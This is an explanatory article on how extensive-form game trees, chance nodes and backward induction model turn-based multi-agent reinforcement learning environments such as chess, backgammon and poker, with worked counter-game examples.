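# Extensive-form games as a model of turn-based multi-agent environments

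## What is an extensive-form game, and why would reinforcement learning need one?

An extensive-form game is a mathematical model of an interaction among several decision-makers, in the form of a tree showing every possible sequence of moves. Play begins at the root, each move follows one branch, and play ends at a leaf, which gives each player a payoff. Chess, backgammon and poker all fit this form naturally. Game theorists developed the idea in the 1940s and 1950s to analyse conflict and strategy.

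Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, developed around a different model, which has a single decision-maker and no tree. Researchers who want to train several programs against or alongside one another need a richer model, and the extensive-form game is one of the two they have mostly used.

### Learning with one agent

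In reinforcement learning, the program that learns is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step, the agent observes the environment, picks an action, and receives a new observation and a reward, which is a number scoring what just happened. A program learning chess might observe the board, choose a move, and receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or for any move that doesn't end the game. The agent isn't told which move was right, so it has to find good actions by trying them (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022, *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*). It also has to balance repeating the actions that have earned the most reward so far against trying others that might earn more.

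The agent's rule for choosing is its policy, which gives the probability of each legal action in each situation. A good policy collects a lot of reward over the whole run, not only at the next step, so researchers score it by the return, the sum of rewards from some moment onward:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward the longer it takes to arrive. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so finishing early is slightly better. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. If a task is sure to end within a fixed number of steps, $\gamma$ can be 1, and then the return from a game of chess is its result,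 which a game theorist would call the payoff.

The usual single-agent model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which goes back to Richard Bellman's work in 1957. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor and a table of transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$. Each entry in the table is the probability that the environment moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For example, a robot that chooses "forward" on a slippery floor might move one square ahead with probability 0.8 and stay where it is with probability 0.2.

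A state, in the strict sense used here, is a description of the present situation that is enough to predict what follows, regardless of how the situation arose. In chess, it includes the arrangement of the pieces, whose turn it is, and the few facts about earlier play that still matter under the rules, such as whether a king has already moved. It leaves out the order in which the players developed their knights. This independence from the past is called the Markov property, and it saves a lot of work because whatever the agent learns about a state applies every time that state comes up.

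Under a policy $\pi$, the probability of a particular run through an MDP is a product:

$$p(s_0, a_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T) = p_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $p_0$ gives the probability of each starting state. The $\pi$ factors are the agent's choices, and training changes them. The $P$ factors are the environment's behaviour, and training leaves them alone. The agent usually doesn't know $P$. It acts, sees where it ends up, and improves its policy from those samples. Chess and Go are unusual in this respect, since the rules fix exactly what each move does and a programmer can hand them to the agent at the start.

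Often the agent can't see the full state. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees a door, but the same view could come from many places, each requiring a different action. A partially observable MDP models this case by giving the agent an observation that depends on the hidden state. To act well, the agent generally has to use the sequence of observations so far, not just the latest one.

### What changes with several agents

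One way to fit chess into an MDP is to treat the opponent as part of the environment. This works if the opponent's policy is fixed, because its replies are then ordinary transition probabilities that the agent can learn to exploit. It stops working once the opponent is also learning, because the transition probabilities then change during training, and most single-agent methods rely on them staying fixed. Wong and colleagues call this a moving-target problem, in which each agent's best policy changes whenever another agent's policy does. Adding agents also makes the learning problem larger, because rewards and transitions depend on the combination of everyone's actions, and the number of combinations multiplies with each agent added.

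When several agents learn together, the best policy for one can depend on what the others do. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the best policy against an opponent who favours rock is to always play paper. If the opponent adapts by switching to scissors, rock becomes the best choice, and two learners can continue this cycle forever.

Game theory's standard replacement for "the best policy" is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can raise its own expected return by changing only its own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option with probability 1/3. Every choice against such an opponent has an expected return of zero, so neither player can gain by deviating. If a player instead chooses the options with unequal probabilities, the opponent has a reply with a positive expected return.

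Rock-paper-scissors is also a zero-sum game, as is chess with the scoring above. *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) defines a zero-sum game as a two-person game in which the players' payoffs always add up to zero. In finite zero-sum games, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least a certain average payoff, called the value of the game, against any opponent. In other games, an equilibrium guarantees much less. In Murphy's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, which gives them −3 each, although they would get −1 each if both cooperated. So a method that finds equilibria has plainly succeeded at two-player chess or poker, but in a game with mixed motives, the equilibria it finds may not be desirable.

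### Taking turns and acting at once

Chess and rock-paper-scissors also differ in whether players take turns, which matters more for the choice of model. Chess is turn-based, and each player sees the other's last move before replying, whereas players in a simultaneous game like rock-paper-scissors choose without knowing each other's choice. If rock-paper-scissors players took turns openly, the second would win every round.

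In a simultaneous game, each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if they choose at different times. Two people who write their choices on slips of paper an hour apart are still playing a simultaneous game if neither sees the other's slip. Wong and colleagues classify models of multi-agent learning partly by this distinction, using extensive-form games for agents that take turns and other models for agents that act simultaneously. This describes common practice fairly well, but the division isn't strictly mathematical, because a game tree can also represent simultaneous moves by placing one after the other and hiding the first move from the second player.

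### The game as a tree

A game small enough to write out in full makes the idea concrete. Two players face a pile of four counters. They take turns, each removing one or two counters, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Writing each course of play as the numbers removed, there are exactly five:

- 1, 1, 1, 1 (the second player wins)
- 1, 1, 2 (the first player wins)
- 1, 2, 1 (the first player wins)
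- 2, 1, 1 (the first player wins)
- 2, 2 (the second player wins)

The game's tree has five leaves, one for each line of the list. At the root, the first player chooses between two branches, "take one" and "take two". At the end of each branch, the second player has the same kind of choice, and so on until the pile is empty. We can use the tree to work out how to play. The first player should take one counter. If the second player then takes one, the first takes two and wins. If the second takes two, the first takes the last one and wins.

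The same example shows the main difference between a tree and an MDP. The moves 1, 2 and the moves 2, 1 both leave one counter, with the first player to move. An MDP treats these as one state, so whatever a learner finds out about it applies in both cases. The tree has a separate node for each, because a node stands for a history, the whole sequence of moves from the start of the game. This duplication is trivial with four counters but extensive in chess, where players can reach the same position through a vast number of move sequences.

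*Representations of Games*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, introduces the extensive form as an extension of the decision tree, a diagram of a single decision-maker's options and their consequences. The extensive form mainly adds a label to each node showing which player moves there, and that player can be "nature", for dice rolls and shuffled cards. The textbook contrasts this with game theory's other standard description, the normal form, which is a table of payoffs with one entry for every combination of complete strategies. Such a table is enough for rock-paper-scissors, but it loses the order of events in a game that unfolds over time, so a tree is usually a more natural way to describe one.

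The idea is older than reinforcement learning. John von Neumann gave an early version in 1928, and he and Morgenstern introduced the term in 1944 in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They defined it using sets. Harold Kuhn's 1953 paper *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information* restated and generalised their definition using a tree, and Kuhn's version became the standard one.

All of them wanted a complete statement of the rules: who can move when, what each player knows at that moment, and what follows from each choice. Players can't even make a binding promise unless the tree includes it as a move. This makes sense for a theorist, who starts with the whole game on paper and asks what rational players would do. But a reinforcement learning agent normally starts with no description of the game and learns what its actions do by taking them. Much of the friction between the two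 fields comes from this difference.

### The question about fit

The most common model in multi-agent reinforcement learning is the partially observable stochastic game (POSG). In a POSG, all agents act at once, the state then changes at random in a way that depends on all their actions, and each agent receives its own observation and reward. The POSG extends the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, the same year as Kuhn's paper on extensive-form games.

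A POSG is a simple extension of the single-agent model, and existing learning code carries over to it easily. But it is awkward for chess, because every agent must act at every step, so the player whose turn it isn't has to submit a dummy move that does nothing. For this practical reason, researchers have generally used the extensive form for strictly turn-based games.

Terry, Black and colleagues (2020), in *PettingZoo*, examined both models while building a software library of the same name. The library is a collection of multi-agent environments with a common programming interface, and its makers hoped it would do for multi-agent research what OpenAI's widely used Gym library had done for single-agent research. They accept that the extensive form suits games such as chess and has worked well for game-theoretic analysis and for tree search, where a program looks ahead through possible continuations.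 But they find it awkward as a general basis for multi-agent learning, mainly because it is complicated and its formal definition puts rewards only at the end of the game, and they propose a model of their own.

Terry and colleagues made that judgement while designing software that beginners could pick up and that would cover every sort of environment, from board games to video games with dozens of characters. A model can be unsuitable for that purpose and still describe exactly the games it was made for. An exact model can also be hard to learn from if it splits one situation into millions of nodes or needs probabilities that no one can supply. But some of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, in Go and in poker, came in games that researchers routinely write as trees, and those results would be hard to explain if the tree were simply the wrong model for learning agents.

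## How does a tree represent every possible course of play, and why does chess fit it?

In the simplest game trees, every player sees every move, and nothing happens except the players' moves. Game theorists call this perfect information without chance. Chess and the game with four counters are both examples.

### The definition

The modern definition begins with sequences of moves and derives the tree from them. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, specify a game by four components:

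- a set of players, $N = \{1, \ldots, n\}$;
- a set of histories, $H$, each of which is a finite sequence of actions. The empty history $\varnothing$, before anyone has moved, is in $H$, and if $(a_1, \ldots, a_k)$ is in $H$, then so is $(a_1, \ldots, a_{k-1})$;
- a player function, $P$, which names the player who moves after each history that doesn't end the game;
- each player's preferences over the ways the game can end.

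The legal actions need no separate list, because $H$ already determines them. After a history $h$, they are the actions that extend it to another history:

$$A(h) = \{a : (h, a) \in H\}$$

If $A(h)$ is empty, $h$ is a terminal history and the game is over. $Z$ stands for the set of terminal histories.

*OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), the paper on DeepMind's software library of that name, defines a utility function that gives each player $i$ a numerical payoff $u_i(z)$ at each terminal history $z$, instead of using preferences. Without chance, a ranking would be enough, since a player only has to know which of two endings it prefers. Numbers are needed when dice or shuffled cards force players to compare average payoffs.

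The histories form a tree because $H$ contains the beginning of every history in it. A game can't reach its fifth move without first reaching its fourth. Each history is a node, connected to the history left after deleting its last action. Every node except the root therefore has exactly one parent, so there are no loops, and branches that have separated never rejoin.

Each complete play is therefore exactly one path from the root to a leaf. A play $(a_1, \ldots, a_T)$ passes through the $T + 1$ nodes $\varnothing$, $(a_1)$, $(a_1, a_2)$, and so on up to the full sequence. Conversely, the actions along any path from root to leaf form one play. Two different plays share their nodes up to the first move on which they differ and share none after it, because every later history contains that move. The number of leaves is therefore the number of possible plays.

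### Solving the four-counter game

The four-counter game has 12 histories, of which five are terminal. The table lists them all, with a payoff of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

| History | Counters left | Who moves | Value to first player | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varnothing$ | 4 | First | 1 | Take 1 |
| 1 | 3 | Second | 1 | Either (both lose) |
| 2 | 2 | Second | −1 | Take 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | First | 1 | Take 2 |
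| 1, 2 | 1 | First | 1 | Take 1 |
| 2, 1 | 1 | First | 1 | Take 1 |
| 2, 2 | 0 | Game over | −1 | |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | Second | −1 | Take 1 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0 | Game over | 1 | |
| 1, 2, 1 | 0 | Game over | 1 | |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0 | Game over | 1 | |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | Game over | −1 | |

The rules give the values of the five leaves. Backward induction gives the other seven values, starting with the histories one move from the end and working back to the root.

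After 1, 2 or 2, 1, the first player takes the last counter and wins, so both histories have value 1. After 1, 1, 1, the second player takes the last counter, so the value is −1.

One step further back, after 1, 1, the first player faces two counters. Taking one leads to 1, 1, 1, which loses, while taking both wins at once, so the first player takes both and the value is 1. After an opening move of 2, the second player also faces two counters and takes both, so the value to the first player is −1.

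If the first player starts by taking one counter, both of the second player's options have value 1 for the first player. So at the root, taking one counter is worth 1 and taking two is worth −1, which confirms that the first player should take one.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a single formula covers every step:

$$v(h) = \begin{cases} u_1(h) & \text{if } h \text{ is terminal} \\ \max_{a \in A(h)} v(h, a) & \text{if player 1 moves after } h \\ \min_{a \in A(h)} v(h, a) & \text{if player 2 moves after } h \end{cases}$$

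Player 2 minimises player 1's payoff because whatever player 1 gains, player 2 loses. In other games, the procedure carries every player's payoff back up the tree, and the player whose turn it is picks the action with the highest payoff for itself.

The result is a policy for each player that gives an action at every history where that player moves, including histories that the policy itself rules out. For example, the first player's policy gives an action for the history 2, 1, even though a first player who follows it never opens with 2.

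These unused parts of a policy still matter because they determine what a player can expect from doing something else. In an example from Osborne and Rubinstein, a firm decides whether to enter a market that a rival controls. If the firm stays out, it gets 1 and the rival gets 5. If it enters, the rival can cooperate, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with 0. In one Nash equilibrium, the firm stays out because the rival plans to fight. Neither gains by changing its own policy alone, but the rival would have no reason to fight once the firm had entered. Backward induction rules out this equilibrium because it settles the rival's choice first. The rival would cooperate after entry, so the firm enters.

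Osborne and Rubinstein call the remaining kind of solution a subgame perfect equilibrium. In it, each player's policy is a best reply to the others' policies after every history, including those that play never reaches.

### Why the procedure works

Backward induction picks one action at a time while holding later play fixed. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that this is enough if every history is finite, because a player who can't gain by changing any single move can't gain by changing several together. Suppose some combination of changes helped, and take one with as few changes as possible. From its last change onward, the new policy differs from the old one in a single move. No single change helps, so the player can undo that one without losing anything. But that leaves a combination that still helps and has fewer changes, which contradicts the choice of the smallest one.

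Every game with finitely many histories has a subgame perfect equilibrium, and backward induction finds one. If such a game has two players and ends in a win, a loss or a draw, then either one player can force a win or each can force at least a draw.

Outside zero-sum games, a player can't count on the payoff that backward induction predicts, because it depends on everyone else choosing as predicted. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue, and each time a player continues, that player loses \$1 and the other gains \$2. With three turns each, continuing to the end gives both of them \$3. But the player with the final turn would get \$4 by stopping there, so the other player does better to stop one turn earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so under backward induction, the first player stops immediately and both players get nothing.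 Osborne and Rubinstein note that people in experiments tend not to stop immediately.

Outside zero-sum games, the way we break ties can also change the players' payoffs. Suppose one player proposes how to divide two indivisible items and the other can only accept or refuse. A responder offered nothing is equally well off either way. If we assume the responder accepts, the proposer keeps both items, but if we assume the responder refuses, the proposer offers one item and keeps the other. In a zero-sum game, tie-breaking can change the moves but not the value.

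### Zermelo, Kalmár and Kuhn

The theorem about wins and draws is usually named after Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician who published a paper on chess in 1913. Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated the paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* and found that Zermelo did not use backward induction, although many textbooks say he proved the theorem that way.

Zermelo asked what it means mathematically for a position to be winning, without relying on vague ideas like the "perfect player". He answered that a position is winning for White if a set of winning continuations covers every reply Black could make. He was more interested in how long the win would take, and argued that it never takes more moves than there are possible positions. If a winning line visited some position twice, he reasoned, White could make the move from the second visit at the first and win sooner.

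In 1927, the Hungarian mathematician Dénes König pointed out a gap in this argument, since Black might not reply the same way at both visits. László Kalmár, another Hungarian, repaired it a year or so later. He also stated the three-way result clearly, and a chronology from UCLA (2017) credits him with its first proof.

Kalmár's paper also contains something very close to the modern tree. He showed how to turn any game into a "script game", in which each position comes with the full sequence of positions that led to it. Players in the script game can base their choices on this whole history, while players in the original game can use only the present position. Kalmár proved that the extra information does not change who can force a win. In games like chess, a player therefore loses nothing by forgetting how a position arose, provided the description of the position contains everything the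 rules depend on.

According to Schwalbe and Walker, the first proof by backward induction appeared in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book, and Kuhn's 1953 paper was the first to link Zermelo's name to the method. Kuhn's paper also extended the result to any number of players, which is why some writers call it the Zermelo–Kuhn theorem.

### Chess as the model case

Chess fits the definition almost perfectly. Under the international chess federation's Laws of Chess, in effect from 2023 (FIDE, 2022), White moves first and the players then alternate, so the player function is simple. Each legal move leads to exactly one position, with no chance involved. Both players see the whole board and every move, so each always knows which node the game has reached. Payoffs depend only on the final result, not on captures along the way.

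Some of the Laws also depend on earlier moves, which a picture of the board doesn't show. A player can't castle (move the king and a rook in the same turn) if either piece has already moved. A pawn that advances two squares is open to a special capture, called en passant, only on the next move.

Suppose White could castle but moves the rook one square and later moves it back, while Black moves a knight out and back. The board looks the same as before, but White can no longer castle with that rook. If White had moved a knight out and back instead, castling would still be possible. A program that stored only the arrangement of the pieces could not tell the two cases apart. In the tree they are different histories with different sets of legal actions, so the model doesn't need a separate record of castling rights.

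The full history of a game is also enough to apply the draw rules based on repetition and move counts. Under FIDE's *Article 9*, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, or when each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The draw is automatic at the fifth occurrence, or after 75 such moves by each side. Two positions count as the same only if the same player is to move and all the possible moves are the same, so castling and en passant rights matter here too.

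The automatic draws also make the tree finite. Osborne and Rubinstein attribute this to a draw at the third repetition, but under the official rules a player must claim that draw, so a game could continue forever if neither player did. Labelle explains in *The longest possible chess game* that chess games had no maximum length until FIDE introduced the 75-move rule in 2014. The fivefold repetition rule, introduced at the same time, originally applied only to consecutive repetitions, which players could avoid. FIDE removed that condition in 2017, and the rule now makes the game finite even without the 75-move rule.

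Tournament chess also has resignations, draw agreements and losses on time, which fit the tree less neatly. A modeller can add resignation and draw offers as extra actions, but the clock is harder to include because the definition contains only the order of moves, not how long each one takes. Researchers who write chess as a tree generally leave the clock out.

### How big the chess tree is

Labelle calculated the length of the longest possible game by counting how many times the players can postpone the 75-move draw with a pawn move or a capture. The 16 pawns can make six moves each, or 96 in total, and 30 pieces can be captured, since the kings cannot. Eight of the pawn moves must also be captures so that the pawns can get past one another, which leaves 118 moves that reset the count. Spacing these as far apart as possible gives 118 × 75 moves, less half a move for each of the three times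 the players switch who resets the count. The total is 8,848.5 moves, where a move means a turn for each side, or 17,697 turns.

The number of possible games, and so of leaves, is much harder to estimate. Labelle puts it between $10^{29241}$ and $10^{34082}$. The lower figure comes from a simulation that followed a plan designed to keep many moves available, with an average of about 45 choices per turn. The upper figure is based on the assumption that players can't sustain an average above 84.3 choices per turn over a game of maximum length. In nearly all these games, players move pieces back and forth pointlessly for thousands of moves, but the tree includes them because the rules permit them.

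There are far fewer legal positions, about $4.8 \times 10^{44}$ according to Tromp in *John's Chess Playground*. Tromp explains in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* that this is a statistical estimate from a sample of two million random positions. He and his collaborators determined whether each was legal, either by finding a game that leads to it or by proving that no such game exists. The best upper bound for which Tromp published a short program is about $4.5 \times 10^{46}$.

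Nearly all legal positions can arise only after at least one promotion, the exchange of a pawn for another piece when it reaches the far side of the board. Gourion showed that fewer than $4 \times 10^{37}$ arrangements of the pieces can arise without promotion, and each arrangement corresponds to at most a few hundred positions, depending on whose turn it is and which special moves remain available.

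Tromp's count of positions also omits some information that the rules use, such as how often each position has occurred and how long ago a pawn last moved. A state in the strict sense includes this information, so the number of states is higher than Tromp's figure.

Because chess is finite, backward induction would solve it in principle. But Osborne and Rubinstein wrote in 2023 that no computer could carry out the procedure, and that no one knew whether either player could force a win. In *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*, Dornbusch (2026) reported Elon Musk's prediction that chess will one day be completely solved. Zermelo thought that if anyone settled the starting position, chess would "lose the character of a game at all".

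### Generating the tree move by move

A program can use a tree without storing it, as long as it has a starting point and rules for getting from each node to the next. Lanctot and colleagues call the games in their library procedural extensive-form games, because short procedures generate the tree as play proceeds. OpenSpiel's current documentation uses the same description.

The sample code that Terry and colleagues reproduce from the library shows how this works. The program creates the initial state, which corresponds to the empty history, then repeats a loop until the game ends. On each pass, it checks whose turn it is, gets the legal actions, uses that player's policy to choose one, and applies the choice. If the game includes dice or cards, the program sometimes draws a random outcome instead of using a player's policy. At the end, it reads off the payoffs.

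Each step corresponds to a part of the formal definition. Finding whose turn it is means evaluating $P(h)$, listing the legal actions means evaluating $A(h)$, and applying action $a$ means replacing $h$ with $(h, a)$. The library's "state" object is therefore a node of the tree, although for chess it can also store the board so that the program doesn't have to work out the position from the move list each time. Even the longest possible chess game passes through only 17,698 nodes, and the program can create them one by one.

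Backward induction needs little memory for the same reason. A program can follow one branch to a leaf, record the payoff, step back, try the next branch, and discard each part of the tree after computing its value. It stores only the path to the current node and the best values found along that path. Solving chess this way would still take impossibly long because the program would have to visit so many nodes.

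Some of those visits are unnecessary. In the four-counter game, once a program has found that taking one counter wins, it can ignore the four nodes that follow from taking two, because nothing there could be better than a win. Alpha-beta search, a standard method for two-player games, applies this reasoning throughout the tree and skips any branch that can't change the result.

That still leaves far too much of chess to search, so programs usually look only some moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions where they stop, instead of computing the true value. Lanctot and colleagues describe this as the classical way to choose moves in zero-sum games of perfect information.

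## How do chance nodes add randomness to the tree?

In backgammon, as in chess, both players see the whole board, but dice limit the moves each player can make on a turn. No player chooses the roll, but it has to appear in the history because the legal moves depend on it. Game theorists therefore add another player, called chance or Nature, that makes all the random moves.

### The chance player

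The definition needs two additions. First, the player function $P$ can now return $c$, for chance, instead of one of the players $1, \ldots, n$. A history with $P(h) = c$ is a chance node. Second, each chance node comes with fixed probabilities $\pi_c(a \mid h)$ for the actions available there, which add up to 1:

$$\sum_{a \in A(h)} \pi_c(a \mid h) = 1$$

For the roll of one die, $A(h)$ contains the numbers 1 to 6, each with probability 1/6.

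Chance works like a player whose policy never changes, except that it has no payoffs and therefore no goals. Its policy is also public, as Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019) specify in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, a paper on how extensive-form games relate to the models used in reinforcement learning. Every player knows the probability of each outcome, even if some players don't see which one occurs.

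The probabilities at a chance node can depend on the history. For example, drawing an ace becomes less likely once an ace has left the deck. But the probabilities can't depend on the players' policies, so players don't have to predict how chance will respond to their plans, as they would with an opponent.

In a variation on the earlier counter game, two players face a pile of three counters, and whoever takes the last one wins. On each turn, a player either takes one counter or tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take one or two. Nobody can take more counters than remain, so with one counter left, both options win immediately and we treat them as a single action. The tree has 18 histories, of which three are chance nodes and seven are leaves.

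### The probability of a leaf

Once the players have settled on their policies, each leaf has a definite probability, which is the product of the probabilities along its path:

$$\eta^{\pi}(z) = \prod_{(h,a) \text{ on the path to } z} \pi_{P(h)}(a \mid h)$$

Here $\pi_{P(h)}$ is the policy of whoever moves after $h$, including chance. Lanctot and colleagues call this product the reach probability. Grouping the factors by player gives

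$$\eta^{\pi}(z) = \eta_c(z)\, \eta_1^{\pi}(z) \cdots \eta_n^{\pi}(z)$$

where $\eta_c$ collects the factors from chance nodes and $\eta_i^{\pi}$ those from player $i$'s own decisions. If one player changes policy, only that player's factor changes. The chance factor is the same under every policy. It plays the role of the transition probabilities in the earlier formula for a run through an MDP.

Suppose both players in the counter game choose between taking and tossing with probability 1/2 each. The seven leaves then have these probabilities:

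| Course of play | Chance | First player | Second player | Probability | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| take, take, take | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | First |
| take, toss (1), take | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | First |
| take, toss (2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | Second |
| toss (1), take, take | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | First |
| toss (1), toss (1), take | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/16 | First |
| toss (1), toss (2) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/16 | Second |
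| toss (2), take | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | Second |

A player's expected utility is the average of its payoffs at the leaves, weighted by these probabilities:

$$u_i(\pi) = \sum_{z \in Z} \eta^{\pi}(z)\, u_i(z)$$

If a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth 0, expected utility equals the probability of winning. For the first player, the probabilities in the four winning rows add up to 9/16.

The same sum works for other policies. If the first player tosses with probability $p$ at the start, and the second player tosses with probability $q$ when facing two counters, the first player's expected utility simplifies to

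$$\left(1 - \frac{p}{2}\right)\left(1 - \frac{q}{2}\right)$$

The first player's best strategy is therefore never to toss at the start, and the second player's is always to toss when facing two counters. If both play this way, each wins half the time.

OpenSpiel includes a routine that calculates expected utilities exactly by visiting every node of the tree. In games too large for that, a program can play many times and average the results.

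### Expectiminimax

Backward induction finds the best policies directly. It needs only one new rule, which is that the value of a chance node is the weighted average of the values one step further on:

$$v(h) = \sum_{a \in A(h)} \pi_c(a \mid h)\, v(h, a) \quad \text{if chance moves after } h$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, player 1 still picks the highest value and player 2 the lowest. This procedure is called expectiminimax, from "expectation" and "minimax". Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026), in *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information Games*, trace the procedure to a 1966 paper by Donald Michie and call it the canonical approach for two-player zero-sum games with chance.

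The procedure also works when a win pays 1 and a loss pays 0, because the two payoffs still have a constant sum. In the counter game, let $W(n)$ be the probability that the player about to move wins when $n$ counters are left and both players play as well as possible. A player who leaves $n$ counters for the opponent then wins with probability $1 - W(n)$.

- With one counter, the player takes it and wins, so $W(1) = 1$.
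- With two counters, taking one leaves the opponent a certain win. Tossing the coin wins if it allows two counters and loses otherwise, so it wins with probability 1/2. The player should toss, and $W(2) = 1/2$.
- With three counters, taking one leaves two, which wins with probability $1 - W(2) = 1/2$. Tossing leaves two or one with equal probability, and so wins with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 = 1/4$. The player should take one, and $W(3) = 1/2$.

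In games like chess, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. This may not be true when a game has chance nodes. For example, the three-counter game has no draws, but neither player can force a win from the start.

With chance nodes, the size of the payoffs matters, not just their order. Suppose a player can choose between a certain draw and a coin toss that decides the game. If a win counts 1 point and a draw 1/2, the options are equally good. If a win counts 3 points and a draw 1, the toss is better, since it is worth 1.5 points on average.

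Search takes more computation when it must average over outcomes. Two dice have 21 distinct rolls, so looking ahead through three rolls in backgammon multiplies the number of branches by $21^3 = 9{,}261$, before counting the players' choices. Alpha-beta search is also harder to apply, because one bad outcome doesn't show that a chance node is bad on average.

In 1983, Ballard published a way around this second problem, known as star-minimax, which tracks the highest and lowest values a chance node could still have. *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search* (Lanctot, Saffidine and colleagues, 2013) adapts an example from Ballard's paper in which a chance node has three equally likely outcomes, each worth between −10 and 10. If the first is worth 2, the node can be worth at most $(2 + 10 + 10)/3 \approx 7.3$. Suppose player 1 already has another move worth 4. If the second outcome is worth 0 or less,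 the node can be worth at most $(2 + 0 + 10)/3 = 4$, so the program can skip the third.

Programs can also sample a few outcomes at each chance node instead of examining them all. Lanctot, Saffidine and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting error that doesn't depend on the number of states in the game. Guaranteeing accuracy in deep searches still takes an enormous number of samples, but small samples worked well in their experiments.

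Cohen-Solal and Cazenave's algorithm repeatedly follows the most promising line of play. It samples one random outcome at each chance node but updates the node's value with the weighted average of all outcomes. They tested it on eight games with ten seconds per move. Against standard expectiminimax, it won more matches than it lost, by a margin of 6.8% of matches. The best version of Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates values by averaging over many simulated lines of play, lost more than it won by the same margin. More than half of the gap between the algorithm and Monte Carlo tree search came from one game, Shogun, and Monte Carlo tree search did better in Azul, so the best method depends on the game.

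### Converting to and from transition probabilities

An MDP has no chance player, because its transition probabilities contain the randomness. We can convert an MDP into a tree by splitting each random transition into two steps. For the earlier robot on a slippery floor, choosing "forward" in the tree leads with certainty to a chance node, which has the outcomes "move" with probability 0.8 and "stay" with probability 0.2. Lanctot and colleagues state that intermediate chance nodes can represent any transition function.

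To go the other way, we remove the chance node and attach its probabilities to the action before it. Writing the transition function as $T$, since $P$ now stands for the player function, this gives

$$T(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{o \text{ leading to } s'} \pi_c(o \mid h, a)$$

where $h$ is a history that ends in state $s$, and $o$ is an outcome of the chance node that follows action $a$. In the counter game, tossing the coin with two counters left becomes a single action that leaves one counter with probability 1/2 and ends the game with probability 1/2. Kovařík and colleagues note that chance moves can always be merged back in this way, so adding a chance player doesn't restrict which games the model can describe.

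Expectiminimax gives the same values in either form. Without separate chance nodes, player 1 picks the action with the highest average directly:

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

A chance node at the start of the game has no earlier action to merge with, so in an MDP its probabilities become the starting distribution $p_0$. Kovařík and colleagues use an initial state in which no player acts, so the first transition can include any random setup.

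The conversion is less straightforward when a player can't see everything. In poker, what a player sees is consistent with many histories, which differ in the cards the opponent holds. The probability of each next state depends on how likely each history is, as well as on the chance probabilities. For example, an opponent who folds weak hands is more likely to hold strong cards if they are still in the game. The player's transition probabilities therefore depend partly on the opponent's policy.

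### Dice, cards and turn order

In backgammon, the chance node comes before the decision, so the player sees the roll before choosing a move. In the counter game, the decision comes first, so the player chooses to toss without knowing how the coin will land. The modeller has to get this order right because it can change the value of the game. For example, a person calling a coin toss is right half the time if they call it in advance and always right if they see the coin first.

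Dealing cards one at a time, as OpenSpiel's *First examples* describes for poker, is usually easier than modeling the whole shuffle as a single chance node. That node would need one outcome for every order of the cards, and a full deck has about $8 \times 10^{67}$ orders. In Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, OpenSpiel gives each card a probability of 1/6 for the first player's hand. Each of the remaining five then has a probability of 1/5 for the second player's hand. Any particular deal of the two hands has probability $1/6 \times 1/5 = 1/30$, the same as after a shuffle. If nobody looks at a card until later, its chance node can go at the point where someone turns it over.

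The player function assigns exactly one player to each history, so it can't make turn order random by itself. Terry and colleagues point out that a Nature move can settle the order first. If a coin decides who starts, "heads" and "tails" lead to different histories, and the player function can assign a different player to each. Chess has no chance outcomes, but Markov soccer, a small two-player grid game, has four in OpenSpiel, which determine where the ball starts and who gets the initiative.

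A random event can also end a player's turn. In the version of Pig that Lanctot, Saffidine and colleagues tested, a player rolls two dice repeatedly and adds up the points, but the turn passes to the opponent if either die shows a 1, which happens with probability 11/36. After any other roll, the same player decides whether to roll again or stop and keep the points.

### Uncertainty about the other players' goals

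So far, the players have all known one another's payoffs. In business or war, people often don't know what their rivals want or can do. Game theorists call this incomplete information. It seems to rule out drawing a tree, because nobody knows which payoffs to write at the leaves.

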